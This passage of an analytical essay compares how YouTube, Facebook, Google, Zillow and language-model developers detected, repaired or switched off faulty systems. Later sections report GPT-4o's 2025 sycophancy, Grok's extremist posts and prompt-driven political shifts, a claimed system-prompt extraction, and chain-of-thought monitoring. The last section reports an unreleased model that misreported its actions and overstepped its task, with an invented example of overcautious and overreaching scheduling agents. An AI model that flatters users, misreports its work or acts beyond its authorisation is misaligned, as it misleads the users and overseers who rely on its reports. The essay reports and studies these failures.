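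A newer audit, *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (Wei, Yang and Chen, 2026), covers channels more like Toy Freaks. It used AI to search 5,051 videos from 79 channels built around child performers for signs of exploitation, and found that videos with more of these signs tended to get more engagement. On 107 videos that people had reviewed, the method found 96% of the worrying ones, but judging by its other scores, about a third of its warnings were false alarms. The link between exploitation and engagement is only a correlation, and a popular channel may simply film its children more. If engagement does cause exploitation, deleting the worst channels leaves other families with the same incentive.

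### YouTube's measures, 2017 to 2020

YouTube first responded by restricting advertising. In June 2017 it said it would remove ads from videos showing family characters doing violent or offensive things, even as satire. In *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, Johanna Wright, a vice president at YouTube, announced that by late November the company had removed ads from 3 million videos and then from another 500,000. It had also closed over 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos. One of the closed channels, Toy Freaks, had 8.5 million subscribers, according to Tubefilter (2017), a news site about online video.

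Wright said that machine learning would find suspicious videos and pass them to human reviewers. The reviewers are necessary because disturbing videos are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 videos are disturbing, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the disturbing and the harmless ones, it will catch 95 disturbing videos but also flag 495 harmless ones, so about five in six of its warnings will be wrong.

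YouTube could not have reviewed every video by hand. People uploaded 400 hours of video a minute in 2017, and watching all of it once would have taken about 159,000 reviewers, assuming the same working hours as in the earlier Facebook estimate. YouTube could have limited YouTube Kids to a small catalogue that staff had watched, as a children's television channel does, but it relied on automatic screening. In March 2018 journalists found conspiracy videos in the app. Fortune (2018) reported YouTube's reply that "no system is perfect", and that these videos had averaged just over 100 views in the app. YouTube removed the videos that Business Insider had pointed out, but many similar ones stayed up.

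In 2019 YouTube switched off comments on most videos showing children, because predators were using the comments. That September, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. Since January 2020, uploaders have had to declare whether a video is "made for kids", and YouTube doesn't show personalised ads on those that are.

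| When | Measure | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| From June 2017 | Ads removed from 3 million videos, then from 500,000 more | Producers' income |
| November 2017 | Over 50 channels closed and thousands of videos deleted | Supply |
| November 2017 | Adult humour with family characters limited to logged-in adults | What YouTube could recommend to a child |
| 2019 | Comments switched off on most videos of children | Commenters |
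| January 2020 | "Made for kids" label, with no personalised ads | Producers' income |

Of the measures in Wright's announcement, only the age limit affected what the recommender could show, and it did so by making some videos unavailable. None of them changed how the system ranked the remaining videos. A producer whose channel had disappeared could open another and find the same search words, autoplay and reward for holding a toddler's attention.

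The FTC settlement was about privacy, but its effect on producers' income may have mattered more for what children saw. Personalised ads pay better than other ads. If losing them halved the income from a successful video, the invented producer with 200 cheap cartoons would still make $100 instead of $600. A studio that spent $700 on one careful film and previously earned $1,000 from it would lose $200 instead of making $300. Cutting everyone's income therefore favours the producers who spend least. YouTube announced a $100 million fund, spread over three years, for "thoughtful, original children's content", which would have offset some of this for the producers it chose.

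### Cartoons at fifty a day

Papadamou and colleagues warned in 2019 that there was no reason to expect the problem to end on its own, now that algorithms were starting to create content. By 2025 producers could use a language model to write a script and other programs to draw, voice, score and upload the video. If this cuts the cost of each cartoon in the hypothetical example from $2 to 10 cents, 200 of them cost $20. YouTube would then have to stop more than 98% of the successful ones, rather than 60%, to make the business lose money.

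Mother Jones' *This is your kid's brain on AI slop* (2026), a joint report with the education news site The 74, describes a channel called Jo Jo Funland that posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day. Sesame Street has posted about 3,900 videos in 20 years. In Jo Jo Funland's song about car travel, children ride without seatbelts and walk in the road, and the lyrics include "green means right".

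Some YouTubers now advise others to make such videos at scale because "something will trend", according to a speaker at a Brookings event (2026). *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that some accounts try out different covers and characters and keep whatever gets recommended. Producers used the same trial and error in 2017, but it is now much cheaper and faster.

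The best evidence of what reaches children is a New York Times investigation, which The Star republished as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). The reporters watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos. In one 15-minute session after a CoComelon video, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images. One of them showed a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg.

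Futurism's *"Educational" YouTube AI Slop Encourages Kids to Play in Traffic* overstated the result of that one session as nearly half of everything the platform recommended. But Futurism also noted that the Times found many of its examples on YouTube Kids, while The 74's examples came from outside it.

Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, estimated in November 2025 that about 21% of YouTube's feed was low-quality AI video. 张 cites Kapwing's count of 278 channels that make nothing else, with an estimated combined income of over $100 million a year, or at least about $360,000 per channel on average. Many of these channels aren't for children, though, and the income is a guess by outsiders.

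It's also unclear how much harm the videos do. The Times found few studies of how short videos affect small children. Most of the warnings in these reports are the opinions of paediatricians and psychologists, who may well be right. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI cartoons full time, told the Times that children's television has relied on visual effects for years. An AI cartoon can be as good as a cheap hand-made one, so a rule against AI would remove some harmless videos. It would also miss bad ones made by hand.

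### YouTube's response to AI videos

After the Times sent YouTube five example channels, the company stopped them from earning ad money and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the app. YouTube had likewise acted on examples found by journalists in 2017 and 2018.

On 1 April 2026 the campaign group Fairplay published a letter from more than 230 organisations and experts asking YouTube and Google to protect children from "AI slop", or mass-produced AI content (Fairplay, *YouTube*, 2026). The letter called for a ban on such videos on YouTube Kids (Fortune, 2026). Android Authority reported that it also asked YouTube to stop recommending AI videos to children on either YouTube or YouTube Kids, and that YouTube replied that it already limits and labels AI content. The letter came soon after a California jury found that YouTube had designed its platform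 to hook young users without concern for their well-being (The Star, *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos*, 2026).

The labels do little for toddlers. YouTube required them on realistic AI videos but not on animated ones, which are what most small children watch. Since May 2026 its software has labelled some photorealistic videos automatically, but a label does not by itself affect whether YouTube recommends a video or pays for it, according to Playtech's *YouTube începe să eticheteze muzica generată cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian report.

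Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that by June YouTube had closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion combined views and was testing surveys that ask viewers whether a video is AI slop. People who make videos by hand without showing their faces complained that the crackdown hit them too. In August, McClure (2026) wrote in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that the company allows AI videos within certain rules but refuses to pay some of the people who make them. Refusing payment is a better remedy here than it was against trolls in 2017, because these producers want to make money. But surveys work badly for this audience because very young children can't fill them in.

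Bad children's videos also remain difficult to recognise. Absurd content, such as a horse hatching from an egg, is harder to write rules for than violent content, such as a dentist torturing a pig. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) sorts the risks into 26 types and uses several rounds of questioning to find them, which worked better than simpler methods.

Nobody has shown that the violent imitations of 2017 are gone. The figures from 2019 and 2026 can't be compared, because the 1.3% is the share of walks through YouTube's recommendations that reached an unsuitable video, while the 40% is the share of videos with AI images, most of them not violent. But producers are plainly once again making large numbers of videos to fit the recommender and keeping whatever catches on. YouTube's earlier measures had removed many of the producers, but making videos this way was still rewarded.

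As of November 2026, a parent can limit time spent on Shorts or pay for a subscription that removes AI-made ads, but can't tell YouTube to leave AI videos out, according to *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026). There is some evidence that this is a choice. Pinterest lets users decide how much AI content they see, so such a control is possible, although it will make mistakes. YouTube also knows which videos it has labelled as AI-made and could have its recommender show fewer of them to children. No published document shows managers weighing that step against lost viewing time, so the evidence is weaker than Stepanov's memo about Facebook's feed.

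## Switching a feature off instead of repairing it

YouTube kept recommending videos to children while it tried to remove the bad ones. A company that can do without a faulty feature, category or function has a simpler option, a shutdown remedy, which means removing or disabling it instead of repairing its behaviour.

The managers of the invented recipe app could have hidden every dessert instead of correcting how they scored saves. Sugar would still have fallen, but users could not have found a recipe for birthday cake. An outsider can often tell which remedy a company has used by repeating the request that went wrong and seeing whether the system now gets it right or gives no answer.

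Shutdowns differ in how much they remove:

| Grade | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a label or category | Blocks one kind of output and leaves the rest | Google Photos and "gorilla", 2015 |
| Restricting use | Lets fewer people use the feature, or lets them use it less | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 |
| Pausing | Switches the feature off and promises to bring it back | Gemini's images of people, 2024 |
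| Returning to an older version | Brings back what the feature replaced | Search in Google Photos, 2026 |
| Closing the product | Ends it for good | Facebook's Trending, 2018 |

A company may try several degrees of shutdown in turn. One is to restore an older version, which is safe only if that version still suits current conditions. When Knight Capital's technicians did this, they spread the fault to seven more servers.

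### The photo app that can't find gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. The app recognises what is in a picture, so a user can type "dog" and find photos of dogs. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a software developer, discovered that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and promised a proper fix.

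In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees said the problem happened because Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch.

For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), a reporter loaded 40,000 pictures into the app more than two years after the incident. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans still worked.

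By 2023 the app apparently missed more kinds of primates than before. When The New York Times tested it on 44 images, it found cats and kangaroos but no baboons or orangutans, and no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys either. A collection that small could mislead, but Google told the newspaper that it had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Apple's photo app could not find most primates either, and Apple declined to comment.

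Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need to search for a gorilla and that a mistake does great harm. The size of the service strengthens her argument, because even a huge improvement in the software might not make the label safe to restore. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each of them stored 200 pictures of people, software that made this mistake once in a billion pictures would still make it 100 times.

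But blocking one label does not stop a system from misapplying others. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image-labelling service tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun".

### Tay and Trending

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. It was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft confirmed that Friday that it had taken Tay offline. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is at least one tweet every two seconds, too fast for anyone to have read them all before they were posted.

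In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. If so, its engineers faced the same difficulty as YouTube's, since the attackers could have moved on to another weakness. Microsoft did not bring Tay back as a lasting service. Seven years later, when its Bing chatbot started inappropriate conversations, the company kept it running but limited how much people could use it.

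CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) recounts the history of Trending, a list of popular news topics that Facebook introduced beside the News Feed in 2014. Human editors chose the topics until 2016, when a staff member told Gizmodo that they had been removing conservative news sites by hand. Facebook fired almost all the editors and left the ranking to its algorithms. The list then promoted false stories, including a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

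Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. *Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) gave purely commercial reasons: Trending was available in only five countries, supplied less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, and seemed less and less useful to its users. CJR suspected that the controversies also played a part. Both explanations can be right, since Facebook had less reason to put up with controversy over a product that earned little. Facebook had improved the algorithm over time, so the closure is weak evidence that the algorithm couldn't be repaired. One of the replacements Facebook was testing let 80 publishers mark their own posts as "breaking news", which left less of the judgement to Facebook's software.

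### Zillow's houses

Zillow runs a website where Americans look up homes and their estimated prices. In 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. It forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later, made the owner an offer, renovated the home and resold it.

Zillow (2021) told investors on a call on 2 November 2021 how far the forecasts had missed. The company had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, but it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5 to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, the plan allowed for a profit or loss of up to $8,000, while the second-quarter result equals a profit of about $23,000 and the fourth-quarter forecast a loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

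Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, said that prices rose faster than forecast early in 2021, so the company bought cheaply, did well and decided to buy more. Prices then rose much more slowly, he said, and Zillow found that it had paid too much. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each one it had bought that quarter.

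In mid-October, Zillow paused new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*. Two weeks later it closed its home-flipping business and blamed the forecasts. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," chief executive Rich Barton said, as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

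The backlog and the bad forecasts made each other worse. A home that waits longer for a new kitchen sells later, so the forecast has to cover a longer period, which makes it less reliable.

Zillow kept the Zestimate, the public price estimate on its website, and Barton called improving it fundamental to the company. A wrong Zestimate may annoy a homeowner, but Zillow doesn't have to buy the house at that price.

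### Two features that came back

In February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini, its chatbot. About three weeks later it switched off pictures of people. Users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers had received soldiers of several races, and Gemini had depicted America's Founding Fathers in the same way, according to MobileSyrup. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke".

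Google published an explanation almost at once. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't return people of only one ethnic group, but it had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

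Although Google knew the causes, it did not begin to bring back pictures of people until six months later, in August, first for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* described a new image model, better tests and exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. Gemini would not depict children, identifiable real people in photographic style, or extreme violence. Because Google had replaced the model, the six months don't show how long it would have taken to repair the old one.

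Apple's iPhones could use AI to shorten notifications, and summaries of news alerts appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps. In December 2024 one summary falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month and that Apple replied in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said that this was not enough, and Apple then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps and showed them in italics.

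Apple also planned to add a notice that the feature was unfinished and a way to turn it off for a single app from the lock screen, according to Silicon Republic. Neither change makes a summary more accurate, so a reader who sees the notice still has to check the headline.

The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the summaries off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee this without human oversight. Under that standard, the pause would have become permanent. Apple restored the summaries later in 2025 as an optional feature with a warning about errors.

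| Feature | Switched off | Returned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gorilla" in Google Photos | 2015 | Not by 2023 | Google blocked other apes and monkeys too |
| Tay | March 2016 | No | |
| Trending | June 2018 | No | Facebook tested other news features |
| Zillow Offers | November 2021 | No | |
| Gemini's images of people | February 2024 | From August 2024 | New model, more testing, no pictures of children |
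| Apple's news summaries | January 2025 | Later in 2025 | Optional, with a warning |

Google replaced the ordinary search in Google Photos with Ask Photos, a search based on Gemini, and many people disliked it. According to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026), Google responded in March 2026 by saying it would add a simple switch to bring back the classic search. This optional rollback means Google doesn't have to decide which search is better, but it only works while Google maintains both.

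### Why a company stopped

A successful shutdown proves that the owner can stop the feature, but doesn't show whether the owner could have corrected it. Correction may have been impossible, may have taken too long to leave the feature running in the meantime, or may not have been worth the cost.

The company's later actions help to tell these apart. If the feature returns and handles the requests it used to get wrong, the correction was possible but slow. If the feature stays off and there are signs that the company can do the same task elsewhere, the company has probably decided that the feature isn't worth the cost or the risk. If the company had strong reasons to want the feature back and several attempted repairs failed, it probably couldn't make the correction. If the company says nothing and tries nothing, the question remains open.

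Google seems to have left the gorilla label out of Google Photos because it judged that restoring it was not worth the risk. When The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, another of the company's image tools, Lens did not name the animal but displayed other photos of gorillas, so some part of the software could evidently recognise one. Google said that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could now tell primates from people but feared for their reputations.

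However, Lens's results only show that Google can find gorillas in pictures of gorillas, which is easier than never finding one in a picture of a person. To settle the question, Google would have to publish how often its current software makes the offensive mistake with the block removed. It could also try a narrower block, such as using the label only when a separate program finds no person in the picture. But the original software went wrong because it was bad at recognising darker-skinned people, and the separate program might fail on the same photos. So Google probably judged the label not worth the risk, without having shown that it could reduce the risk to almost nothing.

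Barton gave investors a similar reason for closing Zillow Offers. He said the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and its operating problems, but could not avoid risking so much capital. Zillow believed the business had to become far bigger to make steady profits. At ten times the size, the write-down would have been about $3 billion, and the whole company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments.

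His claim about the forecasts is doubtful, though. They were too low in the spring and too high by the autumn, so Zillow couldn't have corrected them by subtracting a constant percentage. It needed a model that could detect when the market was turning. Barton said it would be naive to expect no more such shocks. Zillow could surely have improved its forecasts, but it offered no evidence that it could build such a model or make the forecasts accurate enough for the business it had planned. A chief executive also has an obvious reason to call a closure prudent rather than attribute it to a problem his engineers couldn't solve.

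In both cases, the decision depended on how much error Google could tolerate. Raghavan said he couldn't promise Gemini would never produce an offensive picture, but Google brought the feature back anyway. It accepted a risk with Gemini that it would not accept with Photos, perhaps because depicting people is far more important in an image generator than recognizing gorillas is in a photo album.

### Is this the usual remedy?

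The New York Times described walling off malfunctioning features instead of fixing them as "a common industry approach." Its two main examples were Google Photos' inability to find gorillas and the limits on Bing's chatbot. The other cases in this section seem to support that description.

But the same article contains a counterexample. Years after the Photos scandal, Google tested its Nest home-security camera and found that it mistook some Black people for animals. The company rushed to fix the fault before any customer had the feature, according to a person who worked there at the time. The public learned of the repair only because that person told a reporter.

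Companies probably make far more repairs like this than the public knows about. A company might find 100 faults in a year, repair 90 and switch something off in response to the other ten. If eight of the shutdowns and four of the repairs became public, two thirds of the known cases would be shutdowns, although only a tenth of all cases were. Facebook's repair of its ranking bug became public through a leaked report, and Citigroup's new trading limits through a regulator's investigation.

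Companies sometimes switch features off without saying so, too. Apple never announced that its app would not find monkeys, and reporters noticed only because they went looking. Still, outsiders can detect a missing function years later by testing for it, which they can't do with a good repair.

Incident databases aren't designed to track how companies respond to failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists 23 reports about the mislabelled photos of Black people and 28 about Tay. It lists the missing primate labels as a separate incident with one report, the New York Times article, so one company's failure and its remedy appear as two failures. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the companies in the database repaired, restricted or withdrew their systems. Even a careful count would exclude faults that companies caught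 before launch, such as Nest's. Shutdown is certainly a common response to embarrassing failures that reach the press, but there is no good evidence that it is the usual one.

### When switching off is hard, or doesn't help

A company can easily drop a feature that brings in 1.5% of clicks, but it is much harder to switch off the system its business depends on. Facebook's own documents show that usage dropped at once wherever it turned off ranking in the feed, and the company has never proposed removing ranking altogether.

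A feature's profits are a bigger obstacle to switching it off than its size. According to the results that Zillow (2021) published with its announcement, the homes business supplied $1.2 billion of the company's $1.7 billion in revenue that quarter. But it lost $422 million before tax, while Zillow's internet business made $130 million. Zillow could give up most of its revenue because doing so stopped the losses. Companies with a harmful feature that makes money don't have that reason to switch it off.

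Other people may also depend on the feature. When Facebook closed Trending, it also had to remove other companies' products that used the same data. Zillow had signed contracts to buy homes, so it had to keep buying after it announced that it would close its homes business. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on those purchases. In February 2022, Zillow reported that the business had lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Zillow (2023) told shareholders that it had started 2022 with 10,000 homes and ended the year with none, and that about 2,000 of its 8,000 employees had lost their jobs because of the closure.

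A shutdown can also miss part of the problem. In 2017, Facebook removed the ad terms taken from users' profiles but left the inferred interests in place.

Some effects remain after a feature is switched off. X's ranked feed, for example, had a lasting influence on whom people followed. Apple's suspension of its AI news summaries was delayed for most users because it was part of a software update. Associated Press' *Apple pulls error-prone AI-generated news summaries in its beta iPhone software* noted that only a relatively small group of testers and developers had the new version at first, and that such changes usually reach everyone else several weeks later. Until then, users who didn't want the summaries had to turn them off themselves.

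## Whether language-model developers steer better than recommender platforms did

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, withdrew an update in April 2025 within days of launching it. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a new model shortly before the planned date. These look like further cases of switching a system off. But language-model developers have ways of shaping their systems' behaviour that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube lacked or didn't use. They can also check the results more directly, because a person can read a chatbot's answer and grade it but can't judge from one post whether a feed rewards quarrels.

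### What a developer can adjust

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has learned from a large amount of text, then train it on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of weighted "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

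A feed's ranking formula also adds up weighted quantities, but most of them are predictions of what users will do. A language-model developer can reward anything that a person or another model can judge. A platform could have paid people to label thousands of posts as conversations or quarrels and trained its ranker on those labels. Facebook took a small step in this direction in 2019, when it began asking users which posts were worth their time.

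OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which people can compare with what a model wrote. Facebook had written rules about which posts to demote, but it measured the quality of its feed with a metric, MSI.

A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer briefly" or "don't give legal advice", that the developer puts before every conversation. Changing it requires no new training and affects the next answer. Platform engineers can change a ranking weight just as quickly. They know exactly how the new weight changes the formula, but not how it will change the feed. Developers can't predict any part of a new system prompt sentence's effect exactly, because the model's response depends on everything it learned in training.

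Developers can also look for the reasons behind an answer. Many models write out a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the final answer, and a second program can scan it for signs of cheating. Researchers sometimes examine a model's internal numbers too, for example by training a small program to distinguish those recorded during true answers from those recorded during deliberately false ones. Engineers can also examine a ranker's internal numbers, but a ranker produces no written reasoning.

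| Developer's means | Nearest equivalent at a platform | Ability it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Lists of posts to demote | Detecting |
| Training on judgements of answers | Training on recorded user actions | Correcting |
| System prompt | Ranking weights | Correcting, at short notice |
| Tests before release | Trials on random users | Foreseeing |
| Staged release | Gradual launch | Foreseeing and stopping |
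| Reading reasoning and internal numbers | Comparing feeds with and without one component | Explaining |

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, often by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers.

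The update combined several changes. One altered how the model used its memory of past conversations, and another added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a man asks whether he should put his savings into a shop that sells only birdcages. One possible answer is frank about the risk, and the other praises his courage. Suppose the two signals score the answers between 0 and 1 as follows.

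| | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Changing from the first pair of weights to the second makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the frank one, even though each signal still scores both answers the same. The switch happens when the thumbs-up signal has a third of the total weight. Facebook's weights for comments and angry reactions were similar, in that a modest number in a formula could decide which kind of content was favoured.

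OpenAI's standard test questions and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results for the update. Some of the staff who chatted with the model before launch felt that something was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers weighed the good test results against the staff's unease and decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

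The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, the same data that the new reward signal used in training. A model that learns to please people in the moment will score better in a trial that measures whether it pleased them. Facebook had made a similar mistake by using MSI both to rank posts and to judge whether a change had worked.

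Small trials also miss rare harms. Suppose that one user in 10,000 gets an answer each week that encourages something dangerous, and an update doubles the rate. A trial with 50,000 users would include about ten such users instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, the same doubling would affect another 50,000 people a week.

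OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

The rollback stopped the flattery before anyone had a full explanation. Four days later, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". Finding out which one mattered would take more work, since comparing every combination of even three changes would require training eight separate models. According to Fortune (2025), a self-described hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and he pointed to wording that could have caused the flattery.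 OpenAI attributed the flattery to training and mentioned the system prompt only as part of the remedy.

The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first statement thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage, written about a "personality bug" (Willison 2025). The sycophancy was a bug in the strict sense, because the Model Spec discourages it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune he was concerned that the company had trained and launched a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. A written specification makes such a departure easier to recognise, but someone still has to test for it.

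OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials went well. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. If it follows through, it will have changed a general procedure within weeks, whereas Knight Capital changed only the system that had just failed.

### Grok's extremist posts

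Elon Musk's xAI, which bought X in March 2025, offers the chatbot Grok. People can talk to Grok privately, and its X account answers users in public. Musk had promised an "edgy" chatbot that told the truth.

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new text told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that it also told Grok to assume some information from the media is biased. By 8 July Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler".

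xAI apologised late that Friday. It blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code that programmers no longer intend to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported xAI's explanation that this code made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The result, in xAI's words, was answers with "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user", as quoted in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. If this account is right, the failure combined two older ones. As at Knight, an update set off old code, and as in Facebook's feed, getting a reaction took priority over what was worth showing.

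Czopek's explanation puts more weight on Grok's instructions, its training and the material it draws on. The two explanations are compatible, because a model told not to shy away from offence would be more likely to repeat an offensive post than one told to be polite.

The faulty code was live for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI froze Grok's account on X on the evening of 8 July, but people could still use the chatbot privately. The company later removed the code and said it had reorganised the whole system.

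xAI stopped the Grok posts much faster than it could have retrained a model, but only after users found them. It said that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it spot problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It also said it would now block hate speech before Grok posted it, a check similar to the order limit that Knight lacked. xAI had two months' notice that Grok's public account needed such a check, because Grok had already caused a scandal in May by posting about "white genocide" in South Africa.

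### Moving Grok's politics

Musk also tried to change Grok's opinions, and on one question he succeeded overnight. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to "low fertility rates", which matches his own view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

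The New York Times tested whether he could do the same across many subjects. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, together with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the underlying model stays the same, any change in the answers must come from the prompt.

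By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). That means at least 21 questions moved in the direction Musk presumably wanted and about 14 moved the other way. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that later changes moved Grok back toward neutral.

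The system prompt therefore has a strong but imprecise effect on a model's answers. "Politically incorrect" may suggest one kind of answer on taxes and another on abortion, and nobody at xAI could look up which. Li and Gao found a similar problem in simulated feeds, where most of the ranking weights they tried made unreliable sources more prominent. But a developer can discover the mistake in an afternoon by asking the model 41 questions, whereas Twitter needed a control group of nearly 2 million people to measure its political skew.

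The test is limited because it used only 41 survey questions, sent through a programming interface, which are unlike arguments on X. It is also hard to say what would have counted as good steering, because outsiders can measure which way Grok's answers moved but not what xAI intended. xAI says Grok is meant to be politically neutral, and by that standard the July changes failed, and the company partly reversed them. If the real aim was to bring Grok closer to Musk's opinions, the changes partly succeeded.

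### A model that stayed in the laboratory

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to carry out long tasks with less help in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests found it worse than its predecessor in two ways. It sometimes reported its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

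Suppose an office manager asks such a model to find an hour next week when six people can meet, and no hour works for all of them. An overly cautious model gives up and says so, or asks the manager about every clash. An overreaching model deletes a colleague's dentist appointment and reports that it found a free slot. The manager wants something in between, perhaps a polite message asking the colleague whether the appointment could move.

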